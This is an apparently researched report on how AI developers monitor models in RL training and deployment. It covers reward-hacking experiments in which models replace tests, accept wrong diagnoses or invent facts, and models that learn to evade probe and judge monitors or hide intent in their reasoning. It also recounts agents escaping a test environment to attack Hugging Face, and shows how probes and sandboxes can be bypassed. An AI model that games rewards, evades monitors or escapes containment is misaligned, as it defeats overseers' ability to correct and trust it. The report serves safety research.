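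| Attempt | No monitor | Penalty of 3 for the cheat | Cheat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.87 | +1.50 | +1.15 |
| Cheat | +0.87 | −0.50 | none |
| Each failure | −0.87 | −0.50 | −0.58 |

Penalizing cheating rollouts makes cheating less likely. Removing them only stops the update from rewarding them directly, so a cheating rollout still does better than an honest failure. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded Composer's broken tool calls.

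Human review is slower, but a reviewer can find the faulty test or leftover file that made the cheat possible. Fixing the test or deleting the file removes the reward for that cheat from every future rollout, including those the monitor would have missed. Pausing the run leaves expensive hardware idle, so it makes the most sense when an agent may be causing harm outside its environment or when a fault is spreading faster than engineers can find its cause.

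### Training against probes and judges

Wong and colleagues tested automatic penalties and removal on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it using GRPO, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. They repeated every set-up ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. Programming and medical runs lasted 400 steps, and biography runs lasted 200.

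| Task | Reward | Reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3 for passing the tests | Replacing the tests |
| Medical advice | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Accepting the patient's mistaken diagnosis |
| Biographies | Number of facts (double weight), accuracy and quality | Inventing facts |

The researchers didn't prompt the model to cheat or train it on examples of cheating. On the standard programming problems, all ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking, despite a small KL penalty. A run counted as hacked if successful cheats outnumbered correct answers, or if the rate of correct answers fell below half its original level.

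One type of monitor was a probe trained on other data to recognize related behaviour. The programming probe was trained on examples of deception and sycophancy. The other type was a judge model, usually the much larger Qwen3 235B, which read each answer. Its instructions described how the environment graded answers and what reward hacking is, but not the specific loophole. When either monitor flagged a programming answer, the software subtracted 3 from the reward, equal to the maximum reward for passing the tests.

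Most runs still ended in hacking. Models can learn to evade a monitor they are trained against. The model solved slightly more problems after training with the judge than before, and slightly fewer after training with the probe. A model trained without the loophole improved much more.

### Why the monitor's accuracy was a poor guide

To test how much accuracy mattered, the researchers built artificial monitors that took the correct label for each rollout, hack or not, and flipped some labels at random. Versions with 70% and 90% accuracy reduced hacking and preserved what the model learned at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

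Before training, the judge was 86% accurate. It caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless answers. The 70% version of the artificial monitor caught 70% of hacks but wrongly flagged 30% of harmless answers, which should have made it a much worse training signal.

The likely explanation is that a monitor with random errors can still catch any kind of hack, unlike a grader that consistently misses some kinds. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a monitor's errors are correlated and how well it withstands training, in addition to its accuracy.

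They also compared four judges, whose accuracy before training ranged from 85% to 92%. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equal, at 85.2% and 85.7%, but the model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

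Penalizing flags from one judge during training can also make a judge kept in reserve less accurate. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percentage points, while that of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points. A reserve judge would therefore have lost much of its value as an independent check, although Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better instructions might have stayed accurate.

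A probe trained on examples of the hacking itself did better. The researchers collected the examples from three unmonitored runs, and the probe was 94% accurate on new ones. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, none ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking with the seven other seeds, but in those runs the model showed signs of learning to evade it. To use this method, a developer has to let the model hack first and then recognize the hacks, and repeating whole runs would probably cost too much for most commercial training.

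### When cheating still pays

Even a monitor that training can't wear down has to make cheating less rewarding than honest work. Wong and colleagues compare the two for the artificial monitor with 90% accuracy. A successful cheat earns 3.5 and loses 3 whenever the monitor catches it, so its expected reward is

$$3.5 - 0.9\times 3 = 0.8$$

When hacking began to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them, their expected reward is

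$$0.5 + 0.35\times 3 - 0.1\times 3 = 1.25$$

The paper gives the same two figures, but describes the false alarms as occurring on correct attempts. If wrong attempts triggered no false alarms, the second figure would be about 1.45, but honest work would earn more reward in either case.

The same calculation shows how accurate a monitor has to be. Let a be its accuracy on both hacks and harmless answers, s the success rate of honest attempts, and w the size of the penalty relative to the reward for passing the tests. Honest work pays more when

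$$a > \frac{1}{2}+\frac{1-s}{2w}$$

With s = 0.35 and a penalty equal to the reward (w = 1), the monitor must be more than 82.5% accurate for cheating to score lower than not cheating. Doubling the penalty lowers this threshold to about 66%. With a penalty half as large as the reward, the required accuracy is 115%, so cheating would score higher even with a perfect monitor, 2.0 to 1.55. In the experiment, half-size penalties didn't reduce hacking.

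The required accuracy also depends on the problem. At w = 1, a 90% accurate monitor gives honesty a higher expected reward than cheating only on problems that the policy solves more than 20% of the time. A policy that could recognize harder problems would still gain by cheating on them. The calculation also assumes that every cheat succeeds and that the monitor's accuracy stays constant, but the real monitors' accuracy varied.

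### Stronger penalties, and removal instead

Wong and colleagues varied the strength of the monitor's signal by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging and whether the penalty grew with the monitor's score. They measured strength over the first 20 steps, as the average penalty divided by the average reward from everything else. Stronger signals correlated with less hacking (−0.65) but also, more weakly, with more evasion of the probes.

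In the strongest version, the penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing the tests. Under this penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers. Nearly every answer received some penalty, and the average penalty was almost as large as the reward for a correct solution, so training mostly taught the model to lower the probe's score. Such collapses were otherwise rare, occurring in 12 of the paper's 670 runs.

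Removing flagged rollouts reduces the training pressure to evade the monitor. When they were removed, training no longer made the probes less effective, although the model still learned hacks that the probes had missed from the start. Removal did not help when the monitor was a judge.

Even with perfect labels, removal failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution stayed in the training data and received full reward, so the model learned to replace the tests routinely. A developer who uses removal should therefore flag any attempt to tamper with the tests, even when the solution is correct. Wong and colleagues get a similar effect by lowering the threshold, which removes more of these attempts but also more harmless work.

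### Easier problems reduce hacking

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. The researchers built medium and easy sets of programming problems, each the same size as the standard, hard set. Starting scores were 20% on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. All unmonitored runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy set. When hacking did appear on the easy set, it began about 70 steps later on average. Models trained on the easy set also scored about 4 percentage points higher on the shared test problems.

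Easier problems slow the spread of a newly discovered cheat, probably because GRPO gives rarer successes a larger advantage. In a group of 16 attempts, a cheat has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only success. If eight honest attempts also succeed, the cheat's advantage falls to 0.85, and each honest success gets the same advantage.

The difference between 100% and 60% comes from ten runs of each kind, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. The later start of hacking is stronger evidence (p < 0.001). Wong and colleagues also doubled the length of the easy runs to check whether hacking had merely been delayed, and found only minor changes. But developers can't simply avoid hard problems, because training on problems the model usually fails is one way to extend its abilities. Starting with easier problems and gradually adding harder ones may be a reasonable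 compromise, though this experiment didn't test it.

### Results in medicine and biographies

The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold for a flag, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When the monitor was a probe, they removed flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them. The last column shows the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with no monitor.

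| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical advice, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

Both improved medical monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 percentage points, and the judge didn't lower it. For biographies, the improved judge stopped the hacking completely, while the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training. Making the prompts easier and removing rollouts made the biography probe slightly less effective, so the recommendations don't help in every case.

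The medical probe's success also required many false alarms. On test examples from before training, the original version caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of harmless answers. The improved version caught 75% and flagged 48%. If a quarter of 1,000 answers were hacks, the improved version would remove about 188 hacks and 361 harmless answers. Losing that much data is less of a problem for a small experiment than for a company whose rollouts each take an agent several hours.

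Fixing the reward worked better than monitoring in the biography task. With the improved judge, the checker could confirm 32% of the facts, up from 23% before training. When the researchers instead gave the number of facts its normal weight and used no monitor, it could confirm 49%. They conclude that monitoring can't replace careful design of the training environment.

All these results come from one small model that answered without a chain of thought. Each task had a known loophole, and the researchers could label every hack. They also used labelled examples from the medical and biography tasks to set the thresholds, which a developer facing an unknown hack couldn't do. Larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways, and hacks in commercial training are probably more varied. The finding most likely to carry over is that a monitor that is accurate on a fixed test may still fail during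 training.

### Why OpenAI hides the chain of thought from graders

Models that reason before answering often state their intentions, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch cheating even when the final answer looks normal. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models planning to subvert a task sometimes wrote "Let's hack".

A model penalized for reasoning about a cheat can avoid the penalty either by giving up the cheat or by no longer mentioning it, and the reward is the same in both cases. OpenAI found that penalties on reasoning didn't eliminate all the misbehaviour and could lead a model to hide its intent, in which case a monitor would no longer detect the cheating. OpenAI therefore advised against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Under its guidelines of September 2026, as The Indian Express reports, automated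 graders should not see the reasoning at all. Graders should still penalize attempts to exploit the environment, but based on the model's actions.

The drawback of this rule is that a grader has to ignore what may be the best evidence of cheating. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's monitoring, a training rollout that triggers the monitors keeps its reward and stays in the training data. In the group of four attempts above, a cheat detectable only from its reasoning would get an advantage of +0.87, the same as the honest solution. OpenAI may therefore know about a hack and still reinforce it until somebody repairs the grader or the environment. This is reasonable if repairs are quick, but the harm grows with every update before the repair.

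OpenAI also gives up some performance in the short run by not training the reasoning directly. The raw reasoning may be unsuitable to show users because it hasn't been trained to follow content policies, so the company suggests having a separate model summarize or clean it first.

Keeping a model's reasoning hidden from graders is also difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A developer can reduce this risk by automatically checking the text each grader receives.

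Even perfect separation may not keep the reasoning informative. Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalties based only on a model's outputs can also make its reasoning less open. OpenAI says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chains of thought reveal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI tests during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. With such tests, developers could notice that the reasoning is becoming less useful before they rely on it to approve a model.

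### OpenAI's monitoring system

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools. In August, after temporarily pausing some of its training, it announced a broader monitoring system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

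The system first uses activation classifiers, small probes that check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

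Working in stages saves computing power and staff time. Suppose a company generates a million rollouts a day and 20 contain a serious violation. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless rollouts would pass on 19 real cases and about 50,000 false alarms. Spending five minutes on each false alarm would take people more than 4,000 hours a day. Investigators that cleared all but one in a thousand of the false alarms would leave about 50, which a small team could handle.

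OpenAI set two 30-minute targets. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects the activity, even if everyone meets the targets, and for longer if the classifiers miss it at first.

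The August rules require this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they also require it for all other use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies considerably between workloads. In training, inference means generating the rollouts, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the compute for the whole run, which also includes weight updates.

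By late October, OpenAI had changed the first stage. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, its most advanced RL runs now skip the classifiers, and a model reviews the rollouts directly. Where the classifiers remain, OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity they didn't flag, to estimate what they miss. Three problems in that sample would suggest about 60 in all the unflagged activity.

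Evidence that the system works is encouraging but limited. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September training run in which a model reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face's systems. Both results come from OpenAI, and in the replay the company tested its monitors on an attack it had already studied. The published accounts don't give detection rates for a wider range of incidents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that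 outside reviewers found flaws in the system as it stood in July, before the expansion.

False alarms still limit how quickly people can respond. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake staff at any hour. OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The monitors check rollouts during training without delaying it, so a flagged rollout may already have changed the weights by the time someone reads the alert. Stopping the run then prevents further damage, but undoing the change requires returning to an earlier checkpoint.

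## Monitoring and blocking in the deployed product

A company can undo a bad weight update by restoring an earlier checkpoint, but it can't take back harmful instructions a user has already read. It therefore matters a great deal whether a check on a released model acts before harm occurs or only reports it afterwards.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find security holes in a company's login page. The first check reads the request, and the product can block it before the model answers. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse or give only general advice, because its developers trained it to handle dangerous requests safely. That training covers every request without extra computation, but users can get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model ignore its training. Another check can read the answer as the model writes it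 and stop it partway.

An agent also runs commands, which need their own limits. OpenAI's Codex runs them in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the default settings let commands change most files in the project folder but not connect to the network. Commands can still read most other files on the computer, including any that contain access keys. The agent can also do harm without leaving the sandbox. For example, it could insert malicious code into the project's copy of Prettier, a code formatter, and that code would run outside the sandbox if the user's editor runs Prettier on each save.

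Commands that need to go beyond the sandbox require approval. Constant approval requests frustrate users, some of whom switch the restrictions off. OpenAI's alternative is a separate agent that approves or denies these commands before they run. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

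The 99% approval rate doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy, because some of the approved actions may have been harmful. A change like the one to Prettier also wouldn't need approval, since it stays inside the sandbox.

The remaining layers act after the model has responded. The company logs what the user asked and what the model did. Software or staff later review the logs, and the company can then warn the user, restrict some features or close the account. This is too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can prevent another. Reviewing the logs can also uncover attacks that can't be recognized from a single request. Somebody planning a break-in could ask in separate conversations how to scan a network, how attackers guess passwords and how they erase their tracks, each of which a security student might also ask.

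Later review normally requires the company to keep conversations, which some business customers don't allow. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a system for these customers. Software looks for patterns across related requests, which are kept in storage that the customer controls or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI receives only a signal with the type of activity, not the prompts or answers. It can use the signal to decide whether to act against the customer, and the customer can check its own records and appeal. This protects privacy, but OpenAI can't read the conversation to check whether an alert is false unless the customer shares the details.

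### Rare harm and false alarms

As with OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A check with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 90 of the harmful ones, but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

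$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,f}$$

where b is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Here precision is 0.9%, so blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt about 111 innocent users for each harmful conversation it stopped.

A cascade sends only the flagged conversations to a second, more expensive check. If that check has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, the results are:

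| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both checks | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The second check runs on only about one conversation in 1,000, so even if it cost 1,000 times as much per conversation as the first, it would only roughly double the total cost.

The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is usually false in practice. The harmless conversations that reach the second check are those that look harmful, such as questions from security staff. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of these instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 4%. A developer should therefore measure the second check's false positive rate on conversations that the first one flagged.

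The second check also can't catch the ten harmful conversations that the first one missed, which is why developers often give the first check a low threshold for flagging. Auditing the unflagged conversations is difficult when harm is this rare. A random 5% sample, the share OpenAI uses in its monitoring system, would contain about 500,000 conversations and still have a 60% chance of including none of the ten.

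How precise a flag must be depends on what it triggers. Sending a conversation to a second model does little harm if the flag is wrong. Wrongly refusing to answer annoys the user, and wrongly closing an account can stop a company's work, so those steps need stronger evidence.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Running a second language model on every request can double the cost of the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper first check, which Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads the internal activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes when it processes a prompt. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to classify the prompt. The study did not cover Gemini's answers.

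A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores, which works badly on long prompts. Suppose a prompt contains 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1, and a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring +8. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. In the tests, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result:

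$$\text{score}=\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is a weight the probe learns to give it. The code around a harmful request can no longer dilute the request's score. But taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each group of ten tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with 900,000 groups would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time. One version the team rejected flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

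The researchers trained their selected probe only on short prompts. They could also have trained an ordinary probe on long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive. This table compares the selected probe with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
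| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

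To set the threshold, the team counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. Even so, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. At that rate, 10 million such prompts would produce 70,000 false alarms, too many for staff to review or for a product to block automatically.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade in which the probe passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. At another setting, it beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

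The main weakness is deliberate evasion. The attacks in the last row of the table came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rewrote each request as part of a story in a single attempt. A person who can keep rewording a request until it gets through would probably succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't substantially reduce the success of such adaptive attacks. Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini, but these error rates come from test sets and may differ from those in the product.

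### Detecting a reward hack while the model writes

Wong and colleagues used probes to look for reward hacking during training, and probes can do the same in a released model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The monitor was built using two copies of each model, one trained on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. Networks called sparse autoencoders broke the activations from both copies down into simpler features. A linear classifier used these features to estimate the probability that each token came from the hacking copy. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

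To test the monitor on unfamiliar models, the researchers trained further copies on mixtures of the two datasets. They compared the monitor's flags with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, using the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Share of hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
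| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These scores would not carry over to a product in which hacks are rare. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 score of 0.90 when half the responses are hacks. If only 100 of 10 million responses were hacks, the same monitor would raise about a million false alarms and its F1 score would be 0.0002. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o can miss hacks that look like good answers.

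The timing of the monitor's score differed between models. When they reasoned before answering, Llama's score was highest near the beginning and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late in the copies with few hacking examples and was more even in the others. A product that stopped suspicious responses early would therefore need different settings for each model. As designed, the monitor makes one decision per response. When the model reasons first, that decision can come before the answer. When the model answers directly, the monitor averages over the whole answer, so the decision comes only at the end.

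Reasoning also raised the monitor's score for some lightly contaminated models, especially Llama and Falcon, but not for the copies trained only on ordinary instructions. Wilhelm and colleagues interpret this as reasoning amplifying the hacking, but the score is only the monitor's estimate, so the increase doesn't prove that the answers became worse. All the hacking copies learned from written examples, and hacks that a model discovers through RL might look different internally.

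### Finding gradual change

A model can also change in ways that are not visible in any single answer, such as becoming slightly more flattering with each version. Detecting such changes requires comparing many answers.

The simplest way to compare model versions is to give each one the same test prompts, with the same sampling settings and grader. If the grader changes, the developer has to regrade the old answers, because otherwise a change in scores may come from the grader rather than the model. Fixed prompts can leak into training data, which raises scores without improving behaviour. Fresh prompts avoid this, but the developer then has to run the old version on them too.

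Many safety tests give the model a single prompt and count refusals. Anthropic criticizes this approach in a November 2026 paper, Business Standard reports. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well, although a person in distress may need a kind reply and directions to help. These tests also miss models that refuse at first but give in after several follow-up questions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. This standard is much stricter, since a model that gives a bad reply 1% of the time would fail about 10% of ten-message conversations if its errors were independent.

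Developers can also count words and behaviours in real use, such as refusals, clarifying questions, apologies and failed tool calls. OpenAI used this method to measure how often its models mentioned goblins. Suppose a phrase appears in 0.10% of answers from one version and 0.12% from the next. With 100,000 answers from each, the counts are about 100 and 120, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million from each, the counts are about 1,000 and 1,200, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

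Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow trend. If a habit becomes 2% more common with every release, no single change looks alarming, but the habit becomes twice as common after 35 releases, or about a week at one release every five hours. A company with a live training loop should also compare each version with one from weeks or months earlier.

Complaint rates reveal problems that the developer didn't think to count. But they change when the users change, for example when students return to school or a new feature attracts beginners. An A/B test controls for this by comparing versions on similar groups of users at the same time. Keeping a small group on an older version for several weeks can show effects that build up slowly, although those users miss any improvements.

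Summaries let a company study how people use its chatbot without having staff read individual conversations. A model can write a short description of each conversation without names or other identifying details. Software can then group similar descriptions and show staff only the groups that contain many users. Staff might notice that more people are asking about medication, or that conversations about debt have become longer. The minimum group size protects privacy, but it can also hide harm to a few susceptible users, like those in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

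### OpenAI's layers in November 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it combines alignment training, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. It calls this defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. The balance between layers changes as a model moves from research to employee use and then to release.

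During research, OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring, because the model's behavior is less certain. Frontier models train without live internet access, on virtual machines inside a closed network. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

Employees then use the model for practical work. According to the Chinese news site IT Home, they can give it access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. Isolation can no longer provide most of the protection, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, blocking safeguards and real-time monitoring. OpenAI looks particularly for attempts to get around security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorized destinations. It now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all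 internal settings where the models use tools.

Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody can stop the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs. Each job has an ID, which the software running the model checks before generating more output. Once a monitor or a person cancels the ID, the job stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose permission to continue. Detecting a problem and deciding to stop the job can take much longer, and stopping it does not undo actions the agent has already taken. Control Room covers only research infrastructure, and OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models it serves to customers.

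### Monitoring the companies' own coding agents

Employees use agents to write code for training and monitoring, so these agents can affect every later model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a model could sabotage research subtly, for instance by altering a few numbers or hiding inconvenient results.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* summarizes what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about how they monitor these coding agents. OpenAI used a frontier reasoning model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, around 30 minutes after the activity. Anthropic used several layers of automated filtering, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

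These figures measure how much the monitors and reviewers read, which is weak evidence of how much they catch. Thirty summaries could be enough if the filters reliably picked out the worst cases. If the summaries were a random sample and one session in 1,000 contained a problem, reviewers would have only a 3% chance of seeing one in a given week. The 0.1% that OpenAI didn't cover matters more if it always comes from the same tool or team, since problems there could go unseen indefinitely.

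OpenAI has since begun checking more often. According to NDTV Profit, a model now reviews internal Codex activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its work to free up space in its context window. A single turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Automated investigators follow up on the activity the model flags, and can run code in isolation to test the evidence. Some look for security incidents and others for misalignment.

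*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found that additional AI reviewers and monitors helped, but that their reports couldn't serve as proof that the software worked. The clearest failures were in things the human operator couldn't observe directly, such as backups and automated recovery. The study covered one operator on one platform, but a laboratory that relies on AI reports about AI work has the same problem.

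### The criticism from Oxford and SaferAI

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that such safeguards can fail even when every component works as intended. They applied three hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to an imaginary laboratory modelled on real laboratories' public documents.

The most immediate concern is delay. If a monitor reviews a coding session only after it ends, its warning may arrive after the company has merged the agent's code. At one action every ten seconds, an agent can take 180 actions in 30 minutes. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that human oversight is ineffective unless the responsible person can see what is happening, has time to act and has a working stop control.

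Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents left important jobs without a named owner. The documents described the power to pause or restrict a model but not who held it. One named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but no named role could withdraw that approval. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that someone inside a company may well hold these powers, but outsiders can't check.

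Other weaknesses develop during ordinary work:

- Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything and review more code in the same time. Each decision seems sensible, but together they weaken several safeguards at once.
- When a company upgrades its model, the monitors are still calibrated to the old one.
- Agents write more of the tests and documentation over time, so their blind spots become part of the standard by which reviewers judge later work.
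- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and may only check whether the code matches the explanation.

The second problem is especially serious for a company that updates its model several times a day, because it has little time to recalibrate a monitor between versions. A partial solution is to run each new checkpoint on a fixed set of labelled cases and see whether the monitor's recall and false positive rate have changed.

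The analysis identifies possible failures but doesn't show how often they happen. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, and say that other analysts could reasonably have produced a different list. One of their methods assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies publish summary figures, such as monitoring coverage and the time from alert to intervention, and give auditors the full data in confidence.

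OpenAI has since announced measures that address part of the criticism. Its August rules named the teams expected to pause dangerous activity, reviews of internal coding now happen more often, and Control Room gives staff a fast way to stop research jobs. None of these measures prevents a reviewer from trusting the agent's explanation too much or keeps exceptions from accumulating.

OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine its safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, which tests AI systems, will assess monitoring and alignment in OpenAI's largest RL run. Apollo Research will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce and Goodfire will study alignment tests and the models' internal workings.

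In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect what they can verify.

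## Approving, withdrawing and holding back a new version

OpenAI's outside assessors can publish what they find, but the company still decides whether to release a version. Developers usually make that decision in stages, each of which exposes the new version to more people than the last and can reveal faults that smaller tests missed.

### From a finished checkpoint to general release

Regression tests come first because they need few resources and put no user at risk. Software gives the old and new versions the same tasks and looks for skills that the new one has lost. Comparing the results task by task makes a decline easier to detect. If the old version solves 600 of 1,000 tasks and the new one solves 580, the totals alone are weak evidence of a decline, because the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. But if the new version failed 50 tasks that the old one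 solved and solved 30 that the old one failed, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Software can automatically block a new version at this stage.

Safety tests check for known kinds of harm, such as dangerous instructions or lies about completed work. Even if 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers on such prompts could be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

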